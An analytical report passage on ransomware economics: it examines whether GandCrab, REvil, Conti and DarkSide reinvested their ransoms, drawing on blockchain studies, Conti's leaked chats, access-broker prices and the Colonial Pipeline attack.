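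GandCrab and REvil are a good test of the reinvestment claim. GandCrab demanded $600 from a man who had lost his family photographs, and REvil later collected $11 million from a meat company. If the same people ran both, small ransoms may have paid for attacks on large organisations.

### From GandCrab to REvil

GandCrab appeared in early 2018 and spread mainly through spam. In October a Syrian man tweeted that it had locked every picture of his dead children and that he couldn't afford the ransom. Krebs on Security (2019) reports that the developers then released the keys for all victims in Syria, but that those keys contained clues to how the program generated its master key. A week later Romanian police, the security company Bitdefender and others released a free recovery tool. About 24 hours later, GandCrab's developers sent out a new version that the tool could not unlock.

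Quick repairs like this are part of what an affiliate gets in return for the operator's share. A criminal who had paid a flat fee for a finished program might have been left with one that no longer worked.

On 31 May 2019 GandCrab's administrators announced their retirement and claimed that the service had earned more than $2 billion. They also boasted of making $2.5 million a week and of personally earning over $150 million a year, according to ITPro's *German authorities want your help finding the hackers behind GandCrab and REvil*. At $2.5 million a week, GandCrab would have taken only about $175 million in its roughly 16 months of operation. Chainalysis estimates that ransomware gangs received a total of $220 million in 2019, so the $2 billion figure is almost certainly an exaggeration.

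GandCrab's retirement was probably fake too. German investigators believe that much of the group's infrastructure and personnel reappeared as REvil within months, according to Jacobs, in *German police identify REvil and GandCrab mastermind now living in Russia*. In 2026 they named Daniil Shchukin, a 31-year-old from the Russian city of Krasnodar, as the head of both. He remains a suspect, and EU Most Wanted's *SHCHUKIN, DANIIL MAKSIMOVICH* (2026) lists the investigation as ongoing. Similarities between the two programs had already suggested a connection. Both, unusually, avoided computers in Syria, and both built web addresses in a similar, oddly complicated way.

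REvil also banned attacks on Russia and its neighbours. This left the gang with fewer potential victims, but it gave the local police less reason to investigate. In the earlier model, the ban lowers *d*, the share of capital that a gang loses each year, with little loss of income.

REvil's largest attacks came two years after GandCrab closed. The meat company JBS paid it $11 million in June 2021. In July REvil spread ransomware to about 1,500 organisations through software from Kaseya, an American company whose products manage other companies' computers. It offered to unlock all of them for $70 million. By then the FBI had infiltrated REvil's infrastructure, and within months the gang's servers went offline.

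Ordinary victims paid much less. Jacobs reports that 130 attacks in Germany brought in nearly €2 million in ransoms and caused over €35 million in losses. ITPro probably confused the losses with the ransoms when it reported €35.4 million in ransoms across 25 cases. If 25 victims paid the €2 million, the payment rate was about 19% and the average ransom was €80,000.

### Why specialists earn more together

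In the first half of May 2019, before GandCrab had closed, someone calling himself "Unknown" deposited more than $130,000 in cryptocurrency on two criminal forums. He advertised five places in a new service, which he wouldn't name. Affiliates would keep 60% of each ransom for their first three payments and 70% after that, and he guaranteed each at least $10,000.

A hypothetical example shows why both sides might want this arrangement. Suppose it takes ten months to write good ransomware and build a payment site, and one month to attack a company. The average attack earns $50,000, counting the victims who don't pay. If eleven criminals each do everything themselves, each has two months left for attacks in the first year and earns $100,000, so the group earns $1.1 million.

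Now suppose one of them writes and maintains the software while the other ten spend the whole year attacking companies. They carry out 120 attacks and earn $6 million. If the affiliates keep 70%, each gets $420,000 and the operator gets $1.8 million. Everyone is better off because the group writes the software once instead of eleven times.

The arrangement also spreads risk. If one victim in four pays, an affiliate who attacks three companies has a 42% chance of earning nothing, while an operator who takes a share of 120 attacks is almost certain to earn something. Affiliates don't have to pay for the software in advance, so a criminal with very little money can start.

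But the partners can't take each other to court. The operator might keep the whole ransom, and the affiliate might be a police officer or might ignore the ban on Russian victims. A service with a good reputation can reassure its partners. By changing its name, the GandCrab team would have given up whatever reputation it had, which may explain the deposit and the guarantee. The gang also vetted and interviewed applicants, according to Abrams in *REvil ransomware deposits $1 million in hacker recruitment drive*.

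### The million-dollar deposit

In September 2020 REvil made a much larger deposit on a Russian-language forum, which Security Affairs puts at 99 bitcoins, then worth about $1 million. The gang wanted both skilled individuals for its affiliates' existing teams and whole teams that already worked together, according to the advertisement quoted by Sophos (2020).

Ducklin writes in *Where do all those cybercrime payments go?* that the gang was also looking for people who knew about backup systems. He explains that these people could find and destroy a victim's backups and quietly copy the victim's data elsewhere for use in extortion.

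It is unclear whether REvil ever spent the deposit. *REvil ransomware operators are recruiting new affiliates* (Paganini, 2020) explains that some forums let members use their deposits to buy services from one another. Ducklin says REvil couldn't get the money back. *Germany Doxes “UNKN,” Head of RU Ransomware Gangs REvil, GandCrab* (Krebs on Security, 2026) calls it an escrow deposit, which would make it closer to a guarantee than a purchase. That article also dates the deposit to REvil's launch in 2019, but several reports from September 2020 describe it as new.

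The deposit shows that REvil had $1 million to risk and wanted better intruders, but not who joined as a result or whether any of them took part in the attacks on JBS and Kaseya. REvil was already doing well before it advertised. *The Sodinokibi chronicles*, published by IBM, attributes 22% of the incidents that IBM's response team handled in 2020 to REvil, and almost three-quarters of that year had passed before the deposit.

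These sums were small next to the gang's claimed income. GandCrab's administrators said they earned $150 million a year. The 2019 deposits were less than 0.1% of that, and the $1 million deposit in 2020 was less than 1%. Even if they had exaggerated their income tenfold, $1 million would be under 7% of a year's earnings. They said they had put the $150 million into legal businesses, so they may have reinvested little of it in ransomware.

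Another purchase is easier to connect to later income. Less than two months after the $1 million deposit, REvil bought the source code of KPOT in an online auction, according to Bisson (2021). KPOT is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other private data from infected computers. With it, REvil could collect logins itself instead of buying them.

The 2026 Krebs on Security article also quotes Dudley and Golden, who argue that gangs reinvested their ransoms and outsourced work to specialists. REvil did some of both. But if GandCrab earned a tenth of what its administrators claimed, they could have paid for everything described here many times over. A gang with much smaller savings could probably have afforded it too, though it might have struggled to keep $1 million on deposit at a forum.

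### Double extortion

In November 2019 a gang called Maze published files it had stolen from Allied Universal, an American security company, after the company didn't pay. This popularised double extortion. Krebs on Security credits GandCrab and REvil with pioneering the method, but REvil started publishing its victims' files only after Maze did.

Suppose a company has good backups and would spend $100,000 restoring its systems from them. It should pay no more than $100,000 for a decryption key. If the gang has also copied customer records whose publication would cost the company $600,000 in lawsuits and lost business, the company might pay up to $700,000 to get the key and keep the records unpublished.

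The company can test a key but can't check that the gang has deleted its copies. If it thinks the gang has a 50% chance of keeping its promise, the promise of silence is worth $300,000 and the most the company should pay falls to $400,000. A gang that wants to go on extorting people this way therefore has a reason to keep its promises, or at least to appear to.

REvil also tried to sell the data it stole. In June 2020 it announced an auction of three databases and over 22,000 files from an agricultural company, with a starting price of $50,000. An auction might bring in some money when a victim refuses to pay, and it makes the threat of exposure more believable.

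Double extortion was an escalation, because it exposed the victim's customers and employees to harm that backups couldn't undo. It probably required little capital, since the attackers were already inside the network and mainly needed storage, a website and time to copy the files. Any gang could learn the method by reading about Maze's victims in the news. Cable and colleagues write that several groups moved to the service model after leak sites and double extortion appeared, which suggests that the idea spread faster than any one gang could have grown by reinvesting its profits.

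### What access brokers sell

The cheapest form of access is a stolen password. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) studied how criminals sell passwords that infostealers collect. They gathered records of 1.8 million victims that criminals had shared online, as well as about 500,000 listings from the site Genesis Market and nearly 34,000 pages from the site Database Market.

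Genesis Market sold the contents of victims' browsers, including passwords and the cookies that keep a person logged in. A buyer could load them into a special browser and appear to websites as the victim. The median asking price was $5, and 91% of listings cost between $1 and $20. Database Market sold access to individual accounts, such as PayPal. The median price in a hand-checked sample of 599 pages was $7.

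To test whether the infostealer records and the market listings were connected, Nurmi and colleagues looked for victims who used at least five websites that nobody else in the Genesis data used. They found 2,116 such victims and matched 106 of them to the infostealer records. The true overlap is probably larger, because this test excludes most people, who use popular websites.

The price of a Genesis listing depended mainly on how many accounts came with it. On average it was $6.26 plus five cents for each compromised service, and the victim's country made no difference. A login to a large company's network could therefore be sold in a $5 bundle with somebody's shopping password, and a broker who recognised it could resell it for far more.

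These are asking prices, and most of the accounts probably belonged to private individuals. Access to a company costs more, especially if it includes administrator rights over the whole network. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) says the average price of access to a victim fell 69%, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. The figures come from another company, Darkweb IQ, and the report doesn't explain how Darkweb IQ collected them. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives an average asking price of about $671 for 2025, which fits the trend.

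| What the buyer gets | Price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an infostealer for a month | $125–$200 | 2022 |
| Logins from one infected device | $5 (median) | 2019–2022 |
| One online account | $7 (median) | 2021–2022 |
| Access to a victim, from a broker | $1,427 (average) | Early 2023 |
| Access to a victim, from a broker | $439 (average) | Early 2026 |

Darkweb IQ blames the fall in average price on automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of infostealer data, but says that tested access with high privileges still sells for a premium. The average can therefore fall a long way without the best access getting any cheaper. Suppose brokers sell ten excellent logins at $5,000 each and 90 poor ones at $500, for an average of $950. If they later sell ten excellent logins at the same price and 490 poor ones at $300, the average falls to $394, but a gang that wants to attack a large company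 still pays $5,000.

Brokers sell access to ransomware affiliates, but they also often sell to one another, and some customers want access for other purposes. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, compared with $820 million in ransoms. It sees the 58-fold difference as a sign of a substantial return on investment, but the ratio doesn't measure profit, because many attacks don't involve a broker and it leaves out the affiliates' labour.

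Chainalysis also found that in the 30 days after days when brokers received unusually large sums, ransom payments and the number of American victims named on leak sites both rose above their normal levels. This could be evidence that spending on access leads to more ransoms, but as with Koven's spending figures, ransoms may also lead to more spending on access. Ransom payments started to rise almost at once, and an affiliate who has just bought access still has to carry out the attack and negotiate.

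Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, estimated that a whole attack costs $4,200: $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to infected machines and $800 for a program to install the ransomware on them. He used an average ransom of $170,404 to $312,493 and a chance of about 30% that an attack succeeds and the victim pays, which would give an average profit of roughly $47,000 to $90,000 per attack.

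His estimate leaves out labour, which was the largest cost in the earlier example of an attack on a company. The $400 is also the price of 1,000 ordinary infected machines in the United States, possibly none of which belongs to a rich company. But even if the purchases actually cost ten times as much, the average attack would make a profit. Affiliates also don't usually pay the $3,000 in advance.

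### Two studies of the payments

The move to affiliates and larger victims is visible in Bitcoin's public ledger. Oosthoek and colleagues, who found the seventeenfold gap in income between service groups and commodity groups, relied on the public tracker Ransomwhere. They started with Bitcoin addresses from earlier research and added 198 that the public reported in the second half of 2021. Each report had to include evidence, such as a screenshot of the ransom demand, and the researchers checked them all by hand.

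Those 198 addresses received most of the money in the data, so a few reports can greatly change a group's total. REvil's total was $12.1 million, about nine-tenths of which came from JBS. REvil would have looked like a minor gang if nobody had reported that payment.

On average, a service group received about $6 million and a commodity group about $77,000. These averages don't show how much of the difference came from recruiting affiliates. The researchers counted a group as a service only if a reliable company or police source had described it as one, and investigators probably look harder at gangs that make a lot of money. The two kinds of group also tended to attack different victims. SamSam's attackers had no known affiliates but earned nearly $6 million from organisations, so the choice of victim may explain much of the gap.

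Cable and colleagues found far more money by following negotiators, who have less reason than criminals to hide where payments come from. The researchers identified two groups of Bitcoin addresses that probably belonged to one negotiator, then looked for payments of at least 1 bitcoin from those groups to addresses linked to known ransomware gangs. They found 465 new ransom addresses, which had received $401 million.

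They then followed the money up to three transactions onward from the known ransom addresses and found other addresses that had sent money to the same places. They kept those that met the tests Gray and colleagues had used for Wizard Spider's ransoms, including the round-percentage split. These addresses added another $276 million. With the service-group payments already in Ransomwhere, the total came to $917 million across 1,013 addresses.

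They checked the results against labels from a second blockchain-analysis company. About 94% of the addresses had sent some money to recipients that the company considered high-risk, and only eight had sent most of their money to low-risk ones. This supports the results but doesn't prove that every payment was a ransom.

The average payment in Cable and colleagues' data rose from about $250,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2021 and $2.5 million in 2022. The share of payments over $1 million rose from 10–20% to 50–60%. Koven's average for 2021 was much lower, at about $121,000, probably because Cable and colleagues missed many small payments. Their search of the negotiator's payments excluded anything below 1 bitcoin, and victims who hire negotiators tend to be large.

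The sample also changed over time. Most of the negotiator's recorded activity began in August 2020, so the averages for 2019 and 2022 may describe different kinds of victims. The data contain few payments after 2022. Ransoms from large organisations almost certainly grew, since other sources show the same trend, but the tenfold increase is less certain.

The round percentages also show how gangs divided the money. Affiliates of DarkSide and LockBit typically kept over 80%. NetWalker reportedly offered its affiliates 80–90%, but the observed share ranged from 50% to 95%. Conti, which also paid salaries, often kept a larger share for itself.

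Affiliates kept a larger percentage of larger ransoms, perhaps because of bargaining power, or because the services with the most generous terms happened to attack the largest victims. DarkSide reportedly set its split according to the victim's revenue, which gives the bargaining explanation some support.

An affiliate who keeps 80% of a $2.5 million ransom gets $2 million, and the operator gets $500,000. Affiliates therefore hold most of the money that could pay for the next attack, and they can leave the operator. When REvil's servers went offline, its affiliates could move to another ransomware service with their savings, their skills and any network access they had already bought.

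## Conti: what a ransomware group spent its income on

Something close to a set of accounts exists for Conti, the successor to Ryuk, whereas REvil's deposits show only a little of that gang's spending. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its full support for the Russian government. Two days later a Twitter account called ContiLeaks, apparently run by a Ukrainian security researcher, began publishing the gang's internal messages.

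The leak included 168,624 messages that 463 users wrote on the gang's Jabber chat server between June 2020 and February 2022. *Wizard Spider Group*, based on the security company PRODAFT's own investigation of the gang, reports that some of the income went into new tools and talent. The leak let researchers try to work out how much.

### Reconstructing the accounts

Gray and colleagues searched the chats for Bitcoin addresses and found 666. They read the ten messages before and after each one to work out what the money was for. They labelled an address as salary if a programmer had asked a manager to send his pay there, and as a reimbursement if someone wanted to be repaid for a server. To test the method, three people separately labelled a sample of 100 messages. Their agreement scored 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so most of the labels are probably right.

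Only five of the addresses had clearly received ransoms, because the gang dealt with victims on a separate website. The researchers traced the money mentioned in the chats backwards, using the same tests that had uncovered Ryuk's ransoms, and found 75 more addresses that had probably received $83.9 million in ransoms. They then added the Conti ransoms already listed by the public tracker Ransomwhere.

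| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Conti ransoms mentioned in the chats | $3.4 million |
| Conti ransoms from Ransomwhere | $17.1 million |
| Other likely Conti ransoms | $57.4 million |
| Likely Ryuk ransoms | $26.5 million |
| **Total identified income** | **$104.4 million** |
| Salaries | $21.9 million |
| Addresses used for both salaries and reimbursements | $5.4 million |
| Reimbursements | $3.8 million |
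| **Total expenses** | **$31.2 million** |

(The expenses don't quite add up because of rounding.)

Some of the Ryuk ransom money reached addresses in the Conti chats, and Gray and colleagues think it probably helped to fund Conti, the gang's next program. This is unusually direct evidence of reinvestment. But Ryuk was already attacking hospitals and other large organisations, so the money may have helped the gang continue more than escalate.

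### The staff and what they bought

Conti resembled a small software company, with a personnel department, team leaders and even some physical offices. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) describes the main jobs. Programmers wrote the ransomware and other tools. "Crypters" disguised these programs from antivirus software, and testers checked that the disguise worked. Administrators ran the servers, and reverse engineers took other people's software apart to learn how it worked. Hackers spread through victims' networks, researchers looked up how much each victim earned, and negotiators haggled over the ransom.

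A manager called Mango sent the gang's leader, Stern, a monthly budget for the part of the organisation he managed. That part had 52 people in the main team, 16 reverse engineers, six researchers, four people who gathered information from public sources and a new team of three. Their salaries came to $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Negotiators instead earned a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom, or $5,000 to $10,000 on a payment of $1 million.

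Conti paid poorly for the work. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that when the gang advertised jobs at $2,000 a month on criminal forums, readers complained that it was recruiting "galley slaves". Many employees left or burned out. The gang also fined people for poor work and used the fines to pay an employee-of-the-month bonus worth half the winner's salary.

Conti found many of its staff through ordinary Russian job websites, and some of them didn't know they were working for criminals. A manager told one programmer, who had apparently written part of TrickBot, that his software was for analysing advertisements. Stern explained that when programmers realised what they were building, the gang offered them a raise. A gang with enough money can recruit this way even if it knows few criminals.

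The reimbursements were mostly for routine expenses. An employee called Carter regularly asked for bitcoin to pay for servers, web addresses and private internet connections. He listed four new servers, three subscriptions and 22 renewals in one request. The gang also spent several thousand dollars a month on security and antivirus products, partly to test its malware against them, and thousands more on access to job websites.

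Conti's most expensive known tool was Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to simulate break-ins. Its makers sold it only to vetted customers, so Conti paid a legitimate company to buy it secretly. According to Krebs on Security, the licence cost about $30,000 and the company charged another $30,000.

### Testing the figures

The expenses are 30% of the identified income, but that income includes the affiliates' share of each ransom, while the expenses are mostly those of the core team. The 30% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of its earnings Conti reinvested.

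Of 32 confirmed Conti ransom addresses, 17 had split the money by an exact percentage. The core team's share ranged from 5% to 40%, and in nine cases it was 20%. If the core team kept 20% of the whole $104.4 million, it received about $21 million, $10 million less than it apparently spent. It would have needed to keep 30% to break even.

Another investigation supports a figure not far above 20%. According to Security Affairs, researchers examined addresses that had handled more than 500 of Conti's bitcoins and found that $6.2 million had gone to a "consolidation wallet". At about $50,000 per bitcoin, a typical price in the second half of 2021, that was roughly a quarter of the money.

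The income figure is probably much too low, though the gang could have covered the gap with savings. The search for further ransoms could find only those split by a round percentage, so it missed any that the gang kept whole. Cable and colleagues, who had more data, later attributed 312 payment addresses to Conti, compared with 74 in the earlier study. Chainalysis estimates that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021 alone.

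The expense figures may also be too high. Salaries of $21.9 million over the 20 months of chats come to $1.1 million a month, enough to pay about 600 people at the average wage in Mango's budget. Yet Krebs on Security puts the gang's size at between 65 and just over 100 employees. Some of the difference could be managers' pay or staff on other teams. The total also seems to include all the money each address received, even money unrelated to wages. The same problem, on a much larger scale, inflated some estimates of CryptoLocker's income.

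The security company BreachQuest used 255 Bitcoin addresses to estimate that Conti spent about $6 million from January 2021 to February 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*. That is about $430,000 a month, much lower than the $1.6 million a month in the study by Gray and colleagues.

### Maintenance and growth

Much of Conti's spending only maintained its existing ability to attack. Microsoft updated the antivirus program built into Windows about every four hours, and each time Conti's testers had to check that it still didn't detect their malware. Paying the testers did not help the gang reach larger victims, but without their work it would soon have reached fewer. The same was true of renewing a web address or replacing a programmer who had quit.

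Other spending was meant to expand or improve the gang. In May 2021 Stern wanted to hire 100 more people, most of them for the hacking teams. By 30 July the gang had 87 salaried employees, up from 62 twelve days earlier, although its numbers often rose and fell. Stern also told a reverse engineer to study Windows 11 before its release.

Mango's budget allows a rough estimate of Conti's spending on growth. If the main team did only maintenance and all the other teams worked on growth, then growth cost $48,847 a month, a third of the total budget, or about $590,000 a year. This is only a guess, because some programmers in the main team must have worked on new tools, and some reverse engineers must have been repairing old ones.

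If Stern had hired all 100 people at $2,000 a month, they would have cost another $2.4 million a year. Adding Cobalt Strike brings the total to about $3 million. If the core team kept 20% of the ransoms Chainalysis estimated for 2021, its income from them would have been $36 million, so this generous list of growth spending comes to less than a tenth of that. In the earlier model, *s* would be below 0.1 if it counted only spending on growth. But the list could be missing large purchases. PRODAFT found purchased zero-days on the gang's servers, and their prices are unknown.

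Some of this spending clearly helped Conti choose richer victims. On an average day it had access to tens of thousands of infected computers, and it subscribed to services that could identify which of them were probably inside large companies. In October 2021 an employee asked for subscriptions to two business databases, Crunchbase and ZoomInfo, which he said would show companies' earnings and insurance. Conti often set its demands as a percentage of the victim's revenue. It also hired people to phone victims and frighten them into paying, according to Industrial Cyber's *Prodaft report throws light on financially motivated Wizard Spider cybercrime group*.

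A much poorer gang could have done all of this. A few people with a company database could have picked out rich victims. The larger payroll probably mattered more because it let Conti attack many companies at once. One member, for example, mentioned a team that attacked only defence and military companies. The money therefore probably contributed more to growth than to escalation.

Conti also got some useful things without paying for them. Its reverse engineers studied Maze's ransomware while the gang was building its own in 2020. When REvil advertised its $1 million deposit, many skilled applicants posted their contact details publicly. The personnel department at Conti, REvil's main competitor, copied the details and sent the applicants job offers.

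### How much the leaders kept

The accounts have no entry for the leaders' profit, so it can only be approximated by subtracting spending from the core team's share. The result depends heavily on which estimates are right. The table assumes that the core team kept 20% of each ransom.

| Estimates used | Core team's share | Spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and spending from Gray and colleagues, whole period | $20.9 million | $31.2 million | −$10.3 million |
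| Chainalysis's income for 2021, spending at the rate found by Gray and colleagues | $36 million | $18.7 million | $17.3 million |
| Chainalysis's income for 2021, spending at BreachQuest's rate | $36 million | $5.1 million | $30.9 million |

The first row probably shows a loss only because so many ransoms are missing. Based on Chainalysis's estimate, the core team had between 48% and 86% of its share left after expenses. The gang may have saved some of this, but the researchers could not identify any staff or tools that it was spent on.

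Some of the spending was effectively profit for senior members. Gray and colleagues added up the money sent to addresses that individual members claimed, which were mostly salary addresses. A senior manager called Tramp had received at least $1.2 million and Mango $470,000. An ordinary employee earning $1,800 a month would have needed 55 years to earn as much as Tramp. There is no comparable figure for Stern, who presumably earned more.

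Stern spent some of the money on ideas that had little to do with ransomware. He paid programmers to work on a new cryptocurrency platform, and Krebs on Security reports that he sponsored a $100,000 competition on a criminal forum for articles about such platforms. The gang also planned a social network for criminals. These were investments, and the competition may have attracted recruits, but there is no sign that they helped Conti attack anyone.

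The gang kept forgetting to pay its bills. In March 2021 the fund for servers and subscriptions was short by $1,240. In September 2020 somebody failed to renew a web address that the gang used to control infected computers, and Carter thought the gang had probably lost those computers as a result. Any one of them might have led to a ransom worth hundreds of times the cost of the renewal. The gang was short of competent managers, not money, so a larger income would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

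### What survived the break-up

Conti was in trouble even before the leak. Stern stopped posting in mid-January 2022, and employees complained about pay problems. A few days before the leak, a member called Frances told everyone to take two or three months off because the bosses were absent and the gang was attracting too much attention.

Conti's declaration of support for Russia made things worse. TechTarget's *AdvIntel*, citing research by the security company AdvIntel, reports that the gang's ransom payments had dried up. Victims may have feared that paying an open supporter of the Russian government would violate sanctions. Conti could still break into networks, and it attacked the government of Costa Rica in the spring, but break-ins were of little use if victims would not pay. AdvIntel considered the Costa Rica attack part of the gang's preparations to change its name.

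*DisCONTInued*, by Bogusalvskiy and Kremez of AdvIntel (2022), reports that the website where Conti negotiated with victims went offline on 19 May, along with the control panel for its leak site. It concludes that only the brand was closing. According to IT World Canada's summary of the report, some members ran groups that stole data without encrypting it, including Karakurt, Black Basta and BlackByte. Others joined existing ransomware services, such as Hive and BlackCat, while remaining loyal to Conti's leaders. The leaders also took over small gangs and kept their names, and the heads of those gangs gave up their independence in return for many experienced workers.

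This account relied on AdvIntel's sources inside the criminal world, but payment records support parts of it. Cryptonewz (2023) reports Chainalysis's finding that Stern's wallets dealt with addresses linked to Quantum, Karakurt, Diavol and Royal in 2022, after Conti had closed. Cable and colleagues compared where different gangs sent their ransoms. They measured the overlap between each pair of ransom addresses as the share of the pair's combined money that went to destinations both used. They found high overlap among Ryuk, Conti, Black Basta, Karakurt, Royal and Akira.

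Two gangs could send money to the same destination because they used the same launderer or affiliate, so the overlap doesn't prove that they had the same leaders. But in each case, some part of Conti's business outlasted the Conti name, whether a manager, an attacker or a way of moving money.

Conti's most complete loss was its brand. Its reputation for keeping promises was worthless once paying the gang looked dangerous. Its chats and some of its source code also became public, and anyone could now copy the code. Conti could replace servers and software fairly cheaply, as it had been doing all along. Experienced staff would have been harder to replace, but many moved to another gang. The leaders presumably still had most of their savings.

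The American government had begun to pursue the people behind Conti. On 6 May 2022, less than two weeks before the negotiation site closed, the State Department offered a $10 million reward for information about Conti's members. In August it asked about five of them in particular, including Tramp. In February 2023 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on seven members of the TrickBot group under their real names. One was Bentley, who had managed Conti's testers and crypters. A victim who paid him would be breaking the law even if he had joined a gang with a new name.

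## DarkSide and the Colonial Pipeline attack, 2021

The rewards and sanctions aimed at Conti's members followed a change in American policy that began a year earlier. In May 2021, a gang called DarkSide encrypted the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for more than five days, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. Within six weeks, ransomware was on the agenda when the American and Russian presidents met.

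### A nine-month-old service

DarkSide's founders announced their ransomware in a press release in August 2020. The release came out on the 8th according to Arete, a security company, or on the 10th according to Zero Day's *Anatomy of a $2 Million Darkside Ransomware Breach*. According to The Star's *DarkSide hackers mint money with ransomware franchise* (2021), the founders claimed to have made "millions of dollars" as affiliates of other gangs. They said they had created DarkSide because no existing product was good enough. In November they invited affiliates to join.

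If this is true, income from earlier ransoms probably paid for a new service. The founders wanted to look experienced, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But the claim is more believable because analysts at the security company Flashpoint had moderate confidence that some of the gang came from REvil (Krebs on Security, 2021).

DarkSide kept adding ways to pressure victims. In March 2021 it gave affiliates a button for arranging threatening phone calls, and in April it let them flood a victim's website with traffic until the site stopped working. It also offered to tip off investors about listed companies it had attacked, so that they could bet on a fall in the share price. In the same month it advertised for people who could use one infected computer to break into a whole network.

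DarkSide had the money to pay for this. In January 2021 it demanded $30 million from an American company with $15 billion in annual revenue. The company offered $2.25 million. DarkSide lowered its demand to $28.7 million and threatened to raise it to $60 million in eight hours. A day later the company offered $4.75 million, DarkSide dropped to $12 million, and they settled on $11 million. Oosthoek and colleagues found only $9.1 million in total payments to DarkSide, so their data must miss much of its income.

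### How the pipeline stopped

The earliest sign of a break-in at Colonial dates from 29 April 2021, according to *Prepared Statement* (Carmakal, 2021), written by an executive at Mandiant, the security company that investigated the attack. An intruder used an employee's username and password to log in to Colonial's virtual private network, which lets employees reach its internal computers remotely. The login used an old profile that didn't ask for a one-time code. Colonial no longer meant to use that profile, and its security tests had missed it.

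Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the password was complicated. But someone had also used it on another website, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused*. Its complexity would have offered little protection if criminals stole it from that site.

The intruders copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and encrypted Colonial's business systems. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), an employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were closed.

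Colonial therefore shut down the pipeline itself. Its pumps and valves run on a separate control network. Mandiant had found no evidence by June that the attackers had reached that network, but on the first morning nobody at Colonial could know whether they had. Blount said that even a 1% chance of an intruder there justified stopping, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The company also feared a physical attack, so its employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line.

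Colonial could not safely restart the pipeline without some of its business systems, so the encryption still mattered after the precautionary shutdown. Staff ran small sections by hand, but many of the people who had once operated pipelines that way had retired. The company began restarting the whole line on the evening of 12 May.

The pipeline normally carries about 100 million gallons a day, so the closure held up roughly 550 million gallons, less whatever the staff moved by operating the line manually. Drivers worsened the shortage by panic-buying. Blount described people filling garbage bags with petrol and fighting in queues, and one senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations had no fuel.

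### The ransom and the recovery

Blount decided to negotiate on the evening of 7 May, and Colonial paid about 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million, the next day. The company had good backups, but checking them and assessing the damage would take days, so the payment was effectively insurance in case the backups failed. DarkSide's decryption tool worked only partly, and a month later Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems.

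On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the bitcoins. Investigators had followed them through the public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, though the department didn't explain in the announcement how the FBI had obtained the key. The government recovered 85% of the coins, but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply.

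DarkSide's affiliates typically kept over 80% of a ransom, so the seized coins were probably the affiliate's share. The remaining 11 or so bitcoins, worth about $660,000 when Colonial paid, presumably went to the operators.

### Whether DarkSide planned it

On 10 May DarkSide wrote on its website, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society." The FBI was already after the gang, so the statement is weak evidence by itself, but the size of the ransom supports it. Colonial had paid its owners $670 million in dividends in 2018, and each day without the pipeline made the shortage worse. An attacker who had planned to cut off the fuel supply for ransom would probably have demanded far more than $4.4 million. DarkSide got two and a half times as much from its January victim without causing a national emergency.

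The operators also risked a profitable service for a share of only about $660,000, which would have been a very bad decision if they had understood the risk. Flashpoint's analysts concluded, with moderate to strong confidence, that the attackers chose Colonial for its money and did not mean to damage national infrastructure.

DarkSide had thought about which attacks would cause outrage. It banned affiliates from attacking healthcare, funeral services, schools, the public sector and non-profits, but its published list omitted energy companies. The affiliate who broke into Colonial Pipeline almost certainly knew that the company ran a pipeline. After the attack, DarkSide promised to start checking each company its partners wanted to encrypt, so it had apparently let them choose targets without review until then. The affiliate stood to keep most of the ransom, but government retaliation would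 hurt everyone who used DarkSide's service.

The attack was an escalation in its effects, but it probably came about through indifference. It matters for the reinvestment claim because the attackers got into Colonial with one stolen password and didn't need large savings. Earlier ransoms may have paid for DarkSide's software, but the affiliate could have used another gang's software instead.

Reinvestment may have contributed indirectly. Suppose that one attack in 500 happens to disrupt something that millions of people depend on. A gang that carries out 50 attacks has about a 10% chance of causing such a disruption, and one that carries out 1,000 has about an 86% chance. The figures are invented, but they show how growth can lead to more damaging attacks even if nobody intends them.

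### JBS and Kaseya

About three weeks after the pipeline stopped, REvil attacked the meat company JBS, closing nine beef plants in the United States. In mid-May REvil had announced that affiliates could no longer attack healthcare, education or government and would need approval before infecting anyone. Those rules still allowed an attack on a meat company.

The Kaseya attack in July was more ambitious. It exploited a flaw in Kaseya's software that the company had not yet fixed. In Sweden, the Coop chain closed about 800 supermarkets because their tills stopped working. Coop relied on Kaseya's software only indirectly, through the company that ran its tills. The attackers chose to hit as many businesses as possible, but they probably did not know that these would include most of a supermarket chain.

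The Kaseya attack supports the reinvestment claim better than the Colonial attack does, because it used an unfixed flaw in widely used software, and such flaws are expensive to buy and take skill to find. It is unclear whether REvil bought this one or found it.

### The criminals retreat

Other criminals were the first to punish DarkSide publicly. On 13 May the administrator of XSS, a Russian-language forum where ransomware gangs recruited, banned advertisements for affiliate programmes and the sale and rental of ransomware. He complained of "too much publicity" and said the word "ransomware" had become associated with geopolitical tensions, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* reports that the forum Exploit followed a day later and RaidForums a few hours after that.

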